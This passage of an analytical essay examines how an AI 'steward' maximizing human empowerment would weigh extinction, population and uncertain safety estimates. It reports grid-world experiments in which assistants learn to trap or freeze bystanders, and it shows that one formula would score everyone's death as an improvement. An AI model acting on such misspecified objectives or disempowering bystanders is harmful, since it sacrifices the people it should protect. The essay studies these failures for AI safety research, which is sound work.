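The rules compared so far mostly assume that the population stays the same whatever the steward decides. Real projects change how many people are born and how long they live, so the steward must also decide whose empowerment counts toward the total. That choice can change the break-even risk as much as the choice of formula, and the total gives the steward no reason to protect anyone left out of it.

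### People left off the list

Grid-world experiments by Yang and colleagues illustrate what can happen to a bystander who is left out of the count. They generated 100 random five-by-five layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to raise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

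| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that obscures what the user wants. The other assistant has less reason to do this, because it already assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment.

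In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but learned to leave it there, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. People not yet born are in a similar position, because a steward that leaves them out of its total has no reason to harm them or to give up anything for them.

The main experiments left the bystander out of the assistant's objective. A preliminary experiment tested the simplest remedy, an objective that added the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. If a steward also counted future people, people alive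 today could lose far more than the user did, because there may be so many future people.

### Three possible lists

A steward could count only people now alive, or everyone who will ever live if it refuses the project. It could also count everyone who could live under either choice, assigning 0 bits to anyone who is never born.

The table gives the break-even risk for four versions of the research programme under a plain sum of bits. Everyone starts at 20 bits, people now alive have exactly 40 years left, and the future lasts a billion years.

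| Effect of the project | People now alive | Everyone who will live if the steward refuses | Everyone who could live |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more bit each, permanently | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| The same bit, thirty years sooner than otherwise | 3.6% | 1 in 700 million | 1 in 700 million |
| One more bit each, and the future population doubles | 4.8% | 4.8% | 52% |
| One more bit each, and the future population falls by a tenth | 4.8% | Refused at any risk | Refused at any risk |

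In the second row, a person now alive would have 810 bit-years without the project (thirty years at 20 bits and ten at 21) and 840 with it, which gives 1 − 810/840, or 3.6 per cent. In the third row, twice as many people have 21 bits each, so the total for each person who would otherwise have lived rises from 20 to 42, which gives 1 − 20/42, or 52 per cent. In the last row, nine tenths as many people have 21 bits each, so the total falls from 20 to 18.9.

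Each list of people to count has bad implications. A steward that counts only people now alive would approve a project that raised everyone's empowerment by one bit but made them all sterile, even if the project also carried a 4.8 per cent risk of immediate extinction.

It is hard to list everyone who will live if the steward refuses a large project, because almost any such project changes when people meet and have children. Within a few generations, the project would lead to entirely different people. A steward that took the list literally would count nearly everyone on it as never born, and would refuse the project. It therefore has to count how many people there will be instead of tracking particular people. Even then, it treats a smaller population as a loss but gives no credit for a larger one.

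Counting everyone who could live removes that asymmetry but gives the steward a reason to gamble on population growth, as in Jones's example of a doubled population. The steward would even accept a 90 per cent risk of extinction for a chance to replace eight billion people who each have 20 bits of empowerment with 1.6 trillion people who each have a single binary choice (one bit), because the larger population's total would be ten times as high. Philosophers call a similar result about welfare the repugnant conclusion.

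### A score that rises when people die

Heitzig and Potham's formula for the present total, P, adds up disempowerment over a fixed set of people. They do not say in their 2026 paper what happens to that set when somebody dies. The calculations in this part are not theirs, but they follow from the formula with all three parameters set to 1.

Suppose two people have 3 and 5 bits. Their disempowerment is 1/8 + 1/32, so P is about 2.7 bits. If the person with 3 bits dies and the steward drops them from the sum, only 1/32 remains and P rises to 5. If the other person also dies, the sum is zero and P is infinite. A steward that maximized this score would therefore aim for everyone's death, starting with the least powerful.

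The same thing happens with large numbers of people. If half of humanity died and the survivors kept their 20 bits each, P would rise by 1 bit, as much as it would if the research programme doubled everyone's options.

The cause is the axiom that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged. Under this axiom, anyone who adds nothing to the sum counts as all-powerful, including a dead person whom the steward has dropped from it.

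Keeping the dead in the sum at 0 bits fixes the example. When the person with 3 bits dies, P falls from 2.7 to just below 0, and when the other dies it falls to −1. But everyone eventually dies, and if 1 per cent of people die each year and births replace them, the dead soon dominate the total. Each death adds one full unit of disempowerment in every later year, whereas eight billion living people with 20 bits each add only about 7,600 units between them.

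Counting the dead can make extinction look better than survival. If the steward discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, carrying on as now produces about 99 units of disempowerment for each person alive today, and immediate extinction produces 100. At 0.5 per cent, carrying on produces 398 units and extinction only 200. Extinction scores better at the lower rate because it prevents births, and each birth eventually adds another dead person to the sum.

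A designer could avoid this by counting places instead of people. A place would score 0 bits while empty, and a newborn could fill the place of someone who had died. The earlier risk cap of one in a million for people at 20 bits assumes something like this, since it treats the population as constant.

The designer would then have to decide how many places there are. Suppose there are ten billion places and eight billion people. The two billion empty places add two billion units of disempowerment, and extinction would raise the total to ten billion. The steward would be reckless about creating people, accepting an extinction risk of up to 20 per cent to fill the empty places. But it would still be so cautious about empowering people that it would refuse a one-in-a-million risk to give unlimited power to those already alive.

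Heitzig and Potham write that in very large settings, their approach is likely to run into problems of population ethics (how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist) and of deciding who counts as human. Deciding who counts could matter as much as population ethics, since the future population in Bostrom's largest estimate consists of simulated minds.

They suggest using life expectancy to decide how much each person's later years should count in their appendix's alternative formula, which combines people last. This would give less weight to the years after an ordinary death, but the steward would still need to know who was on the list.

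### Extinction compared with separate deaths

Suppose the designer has settled on a list of N people. If all parameters are set to 1, each death adds the same amount of disempowerment, no matter how many other people have died. Extinction is then exactly as bad as N separate deaths.

Raising η, which controls aversion to inequality over time, makes extinction worse than one death today multiplied by eight billion. At η = 1.1, within the range that Heitzig and Potham recommended in 2025, the death of eight billion people at 20 bits counts about 3.6 times as much as that product. At η = 2, it counts about half a million times as much.

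The philosopher Derek Parfit thought extinction was much worse than its death toll alone would make it. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between the two wars was greater. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) describes and adapts this thought experiment.

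A higher η represents his view poorly. The last 1 per cent of deaths outweigh the other 99 per cent at a single moment only if 0.99 raised to the power η is below one half, which requires an η of about 69. With that η and the other parameters at 1, the risk cap at 20 bits would be 2⁻¹³⁸⁰.

Counting future people supports Parfit's claim much more simply. Suppose a war kills 99 per cent of people, and the population stays at that reduced level for 1,000 years before recovering completely. Under a plain sum of bits, the loss equals 990 years at today's total. If the war killed the survivors too, almost all of the next billion years would also be lost, which is about a million times as much. This argument holds even if the species has no value beyond that of the people who would have lived.

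The claim that extinction is worse than the deaths it contains requires future years to count nearly in full. With a discount of 1 per cent a year, the difference between 99 and 100 per cent dead is greater than the difference between none and 99 per cent dead only if humanity would recover from the 99 per cent loss within about 70 years.

Parfit's comparison also requires survivors to have a good chance of recovering, above one half if the future is very long and we don't discount it. If the chance were only 30 per cent, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would destroy 70 per cent of the expected long-term future, and killing the survivors would destroy the remaining 30 per cent. Someone could therefore share Parfit's values and still disagree with him about a particular war.

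### What people can do together

A sum over individuals may also miss what people can achieve only by cooperating. Suppose a door opens only when two people turn their keys at the same time. If neither can count on the other, each can reach only one outcome, a closed door, and so has 0 bits of empowerment. Together they can choose whether the door opens, which gives them 1 bit.

In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest measuring the power of groups as well. The steward would estimate how well each group's members could achieve shared goals, then calculate P from the power of every possible group.

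They don't develop the idea, but applying their formula to groups makes the last death worse than any other. Three people form seven groups, counting each individual as a group of one. Suppose a group keeps many options while any member is alive and falls to 0 bits when all its members are dead. One group is at 0 bits after the first death, three are after the second, and all seven are after the third. The last death therefore adds four groups, more than the first two deaths combined.

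The same pattern holds for any number of people. This agrees with Parfit's ranking without any appeal to the future, but it gives extinction far too much weight. If everyone except ten people died, the loss would be only about a thousandth of the loss from extinction. A steward would therefore accept the certain death of all but ten people to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

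A more moderate rule would count each individual and also give extra weight to humanity's collective power. This would work much like the finite extra weight on extinction discussed earlier, except that humanity can lose collective power long before the last person dies. Eighty million scattered survivors probably could not make advanced computer chips or run a worldwide vaccination programme. Collective power is therefore a reason to treat any collapse of civilization as worse than the deaths it causes, but only partly a reason to single out extinction.

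### Whether people judge extinction uniquely bad

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's prediction about what most people would think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, and were then asked whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers took those who chose the latter to find extinction uniquely bad.

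Other versions of the question each changed one feature: one replaced people with zebras, another replaced death with sterility, a third reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and a fourth promised a very long and wonderful future unless humanity went extinct. The table shows the percentage of participants giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

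| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

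Parfit's prediction was right for the general public and for Oxford students. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The British result for sterility supports this, since nobody dies in that version, but in the US sample the difference between the sterility version and the original question was not quite statistically significant.

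In both versions that described the long-term future, participants also read that humanity could, or would, recover from losing 80 per cent of its people. Some participants answering the original question may have doubted this, and on Parfit's reasoning that could change the answer. The experiments do not separate those doubts from neglect of the future. Participants also judged only which difference was greater, so a designer cannot use their answers to determine how much extra weight to give extinction.

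In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. Schubert and colleagues also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint of 4. A steward that counted everyone who could live would value adding new people much more than these participants did.

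The original team ran the US and Oxford replications. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in the United States and China that asked different questions from the original studies. In each of three samples, 66 to 70 per cent of participants called extinction within the next century bad, and most of the others called it neither good nor bad. When Americans ranked eight priorities for society, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

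The median American estimated the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 per cent. These thresholds are a poor guide to how much weight a steward should give extinction, because they change easily. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about a risk to a city of one million people before asking about human extinction, the median threshold for extinction fell from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. The same participants did not prioritise preventing extinction over other causes any more than a control group did.

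The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. A steward could take future generations into account by adding them to the list of people it counts. But a total of people's options does not count pain, and gives no value to past achievements once nobody is left to use them.

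## Whether the risks and the options can be measured

Every rule needs the probability that a project ends humanity and the number of bits people would have with and without it. The examples so far have supplied both, but a real steward would have to estimate them, and some rules need far more precise estimates than others. At 30 bits, a plain sum accepts an extinction risk of up to 3.2 per cent for doubling everyone's options, so an estimate accurate to about a percentage point would often be enough. Heitzig and Potham's formula with all three parameters at 1 would need an estimate accurate to less than a billionth.

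### How far forecasts diverge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events a few months or years ahead. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in world population to below 5,000. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The participants argued for months, but the gap between the two groups hardly narrowed. The public's median estimates in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, widen the range further.

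Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' figure comes to about 0.08 per cent a year and the superforecasters' to about 0.013 per cent. The system for stopping new diseases described earlier adds a one-off risk of 0.5 per cent and halves the background risk. It would take about 13 years to make up for the added risk on the experts' figure, and about 78 years on the superforecasters'. A steward that looked 50 years ahead would therefore build the system if it used the experts' figure, but not if it used the superforecasters'.

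Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which estimate was better. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions whose answers could later be checked, but nobody would be alive to check a forecast after human extinction. Survival would be only weak evidence for one estimate over the other, because it is 99 per cent likely on one and 94 per cent likely on the other.

These forecasts also cover many causes at once, but a steward needs to know how much risk a single project adds. To estimate that, it would have to rely on someone's analysis of how the project could go wrong.

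### When the analysis may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report calculates that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and we put the risk of catastrophe at one in 1,000 if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This makes the total risk just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report had calculated a risk of zero, the total would be one in a million.

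When everyone has 30 bits, Heitzig and Potham's formula caps acceptable risk at about one in a billion. If every project's analysis carries this much doubt, every project fails the formula's test, however large its benefits and however small its calculated risk. The research programme still fails when everyone has 20 bits, because its break-even risk is then about one in 2.1 million.

This problem hardly affects looser rules. The bounded score with a 10 per cent limit on total risk allows a 0.81 per cent risk for a doubling at 30 bits, about 8,000 times the risk that comes from possible flaws. The problem affects a plain sum mainly when a project only brings a gain forward. With a billion-year future, a doubling from 20 bits would have to arrive about 21,000 years early to justify a one-in-a-million risk.

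### How often safety arguments fail

The conclusion depends on two guesses of one in 1,000, and there is better evidence for the first. One analysis of biomedical papers, which Ord and colleagues cite, estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all journals' papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in papers sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes that would rarely change a conclusion about whether an experiment is safe.

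Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Arithmetic errors are common even when lives are at stake. Hospitals give about 1 to 2 per cent of drugs in the wrong dose.

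Many more people will check a report on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth than will check a biomedical paper, so the two are not very comparable. Ord and colleagues give a closer comparison from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Before it opened, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. That analysis needed about 30 steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent.

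Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but anyone able to assess the risk must live on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

So the experts had missed a real flaw, and it was harmless. This supports a fairly high chance that a safety argument is flawed, together with a low chance of catastrophe if it is. We can't tell from a single case how low that second chance is. If it were one in a million instead of the guessed one in 1,000, possible flaws would add only one in a billion to the risk. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what this number should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the more powerful machine near Geneva. They calculate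 that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They think it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

### What would satisfy a very low cap

Claiming a smaller calculated risk makes almost no difference once that risk is far below the allowance for flaws. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a one-in-a-million allowance for flaws, the total risk would be practically the same if the calculated risk were 10⁻⁹. A developer therefore can't win approval by exaggerating how small the calculated risk is.

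Independent arguments help more, as in the main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, which gave three reasons not to fear black holes the collider might create. They should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown whether such black holes were dangerous. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

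If each argument has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that two arguments are both flawed is one in a million. If disaster then has a one-in-1,000 chance, the allowance for flaws falls to one in a billion. A third argument reduces it to one in a trillion. A cap of one in a billion is then attainable.

But arguments are rarely so independent. They may share a theory, or come from people who all hope for the same answer. If there is a one-in-10,000 chance of an error that undermines all of them, the allowance never falls below one in 10 million, however many arguments the developer supplies. The collider's defenders also had an unusual advantage, because similar collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years. There would be no such record for a research programme that gave people powers nobody has had before.

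A flawed analysis could have overstated the risk as well as understated it. An estimate of 30 per cent could be far off in either direction, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by much more. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and we should accept the report's figure, the total risk is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the cap.

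A more serious worry is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for this to happen, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. This answer works for pencils but not for a programme that could lead to an engineered plague, because we can see how accepting the programme might be worse than refusing it.

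But refusing may also carry unsuspected dangers, and the steward needs the difference between the risk of refusing and the risk of accepting. If it guesses that hidden dangers add one in a million to each, an error of a tenth of a per cent in either guess is as large as the whole cap, so its decision would depend on errors in its guesses.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is just one of the options. To the objection that taking tiny risks seriously would prohibit almost anything, it replies that this hardly applies to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. A steward with a cap of one in a billion can't use this reply, since its rule makes tiny probabilities decisive. People can know some very small probabilities,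 such as the odds of winning a lottery, but only because they know exactly how a lottery works.

### How finely to divide the world

Estimates of empowerment depend on how finely the steward divides outcomes, and uneven division can change which projects look best. Suppose a steward's model distinguishes 1,024 colours of car but records health only as "sick" or "well". Letting a healthy person choose any colour would then add 10 bits of empowerment, while letting a sick person choose to be well would add only one.

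Heitzig and Potham recognize this problem in Appendix E of their 2026 paper. A list of possible goals can distort the measure by mistake or through manipulation, they write, because it may split some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest doing without a separate list and treating every state in the steward's model of the world as a possible goal. When each state can be reached by only one path, a person's power I in state s then follows from their power in the states that might come next:

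2^I(s) = 1 + γₕ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′).

The 1 stands for the current state, which the person has already reached. Pr(s′) is the probability that they reach the next state s′ if they try to. The formula is also quicker to compute, since the steward no longer has to work through a list of goals. When several paths lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham keep the formula but count each possible path as a goal.

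This means the designer no longer controls the list, but the count still depends on how the model divides up the world, and now also on how it divides up time. With γₕ at 0.99 and ζ at 2, a prisoner who has no choices and passes from one state to the next forever has a sum of 1 + 0.98 + 0.96 and so on, or about 50, which gives 5.7 bits. If the modeller halves the length of each step and adjusts the discount to match, the prisoner has 6.6 bits. The increase is about as much as one real binary choice at the start would have added.

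For someone who has choices, the number of possible paths soon outweighs everything else in the score. A person with one reliable binary choice at each of 1,000 steps would score about 972 bits. Doubling the number of steps would roughly double that score, so the measure would mostly reflect the model's time horizon.

The formula also affects the score for extinction. An empty world passes from one state to the next as the prisoner does, so a model that kept counting the dead and ran forever would give each of them 5.7 bits. For a living population that stays at 20 bits, and with ρ, ξ and η all at 1, this would raise the risk cap from one in a million to about one in 21,000. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this consequence. In 2025 they had rejected the similar idea of identifying goals with single end states, partly because the resulting set would "not behave well under world model refinements".

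A designer could fix one description of the world before anyone proposes a project, and use it for every project. That would stop developers from choosing whichever description favors their own plan, but the description could still be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that the training of the model, its level of detail and the choice of goals could all produce "convenient" but inaccurate pictures of the world, and so lead the AI system into wishful thinking.

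### Options nobody has thought of

Even a perfect description of today's world would leave out discoveries nobody has yet conceived. A steward in Kelvin's time could not have listed radiotherapy, nuclear power or the atomic bomb among the results of letting physicists continue, because nobody knew that radioactivity existed.

Missing options like these make a steward more likely to refuse a project. Suppose people have 30 bits each and a project would give them 10 more, but nine of those depend on discoveries nobody can yet describe. The steward counts only one extra bit, so under a plain sum it would accept a risk of up to 3.2 per cent, when the full gain would justify 25 per cent. If the project carries a 5 per cent risk, the steward expects 0.95 × 31, or about 29.5 bits, which is less than the current 30, and refuses. The true expectation is 0.95 × 40, or 38 bits.

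This mistake affects the bounded formula much less when all three parameters are 1, because the first extra bit already brings it halfway to the cap. Counting one extra bit instead of 10 cuts the acceptable risk by about half. But the formula is extremely sensitive to mistakes about what people can do today. Counting 20 bits when they have 30 makes the cap a thousand times too high.

Undercounting does not always favour refusal, though, because extinction would also prevent discoveries that nobody can list. Suppose people are about to reach 60 bits without the project, which would add one more. Under a plain sum, the break-even risk is about 1.6 per cent, but a steward that expects people to stay at 30 bits will accept about twice that. The bias towards refusal is therefore strongest when the unseen discoveries depend on the project, and it can reverse when they would have happened anyway.

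A steward could add an allowance for unknown options, based on how many options past projects unexpectedly produced. But somebody would have to count those options too, and developers would claim that their own projects would open up unforeseen options, as the discovery of radioactivity did.

### What experiments have tested

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 objective in a small gridworld with one robot and one human. The human wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door but could not open the door. The robot did not know the human's goal and treated every open cell as a possible one. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1 and η to 1.1, with both discount factors at 0.99. The robot used soft maximization, with a strength that rose to 5 during training.

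In training, the robot first built a model of how the human would pursue each possible goal, then learned which of its own actions raised the human's long-term power. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from a measure of someone else's power, without knowing their goal or receiving a reward for any of the steps. But five runs are too few to show that the method is reliable, since one that failed 45 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five runs about 5 per cent of the time. The setup also can't test most of the formula. It has only one human, so it can't test how the formula treats inequality between people, and opening the door would probably score well under any rule that values access to more cells. Nobody in the gridworld can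 die, so the experiment provides no evidence about how such a robot would weigh extinction.

Adding a small risk of death would not be enough, because this way of learning handles rare disasters badly. The robot updated its estimates by moving them a tenth of the way towards each new result. If an action ended the world once in a million tries, the estimates would usually reflect no danger at all. Just after a disaster they would imply a risk of about one in 10, which would fade back towards zero over the next few dozen tries. A steward would have to estimate such risks from its model of the world, and those estimates would be only as reliable as the analysis behind them. Testing cannot replace that analysis, since it would take about three billion runs without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below one in a billion.

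Heitzig and Potham promised a companion paper on estimating their measures at larger scales and validating the approach empirically. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later used simulations to study a narrower question, how closely different measures of power agree. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations in which one person chose once among eight actions with five possible outcomes. Channel capacity and goal-based power ranked a pair of situations in the same order about four times out of five. The setup made agreement more likely, because every outcome was something the person might want. Even so, the choice of measure would often have changed which of two situations looked better.

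Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a measure that a company could estimate from records of how people use an AI system. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy a goal by chance. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, and each interaction satisfies one of them on average. If people attain their goal 90 per cent of the time, the outcomes carry at least 2.25 of a possible 3 bits of information about which goal they were pursuing. If the success rate falls to 50 per cent, the minimum falls to 0.6 bits.

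A fall like that could warn of gradual disempowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the calculation for monitoring, not as a target for training. It needs reliable records of what people wanted and whether they got it. It can track the power people have now, but no such records exist for a project nobody has tried.
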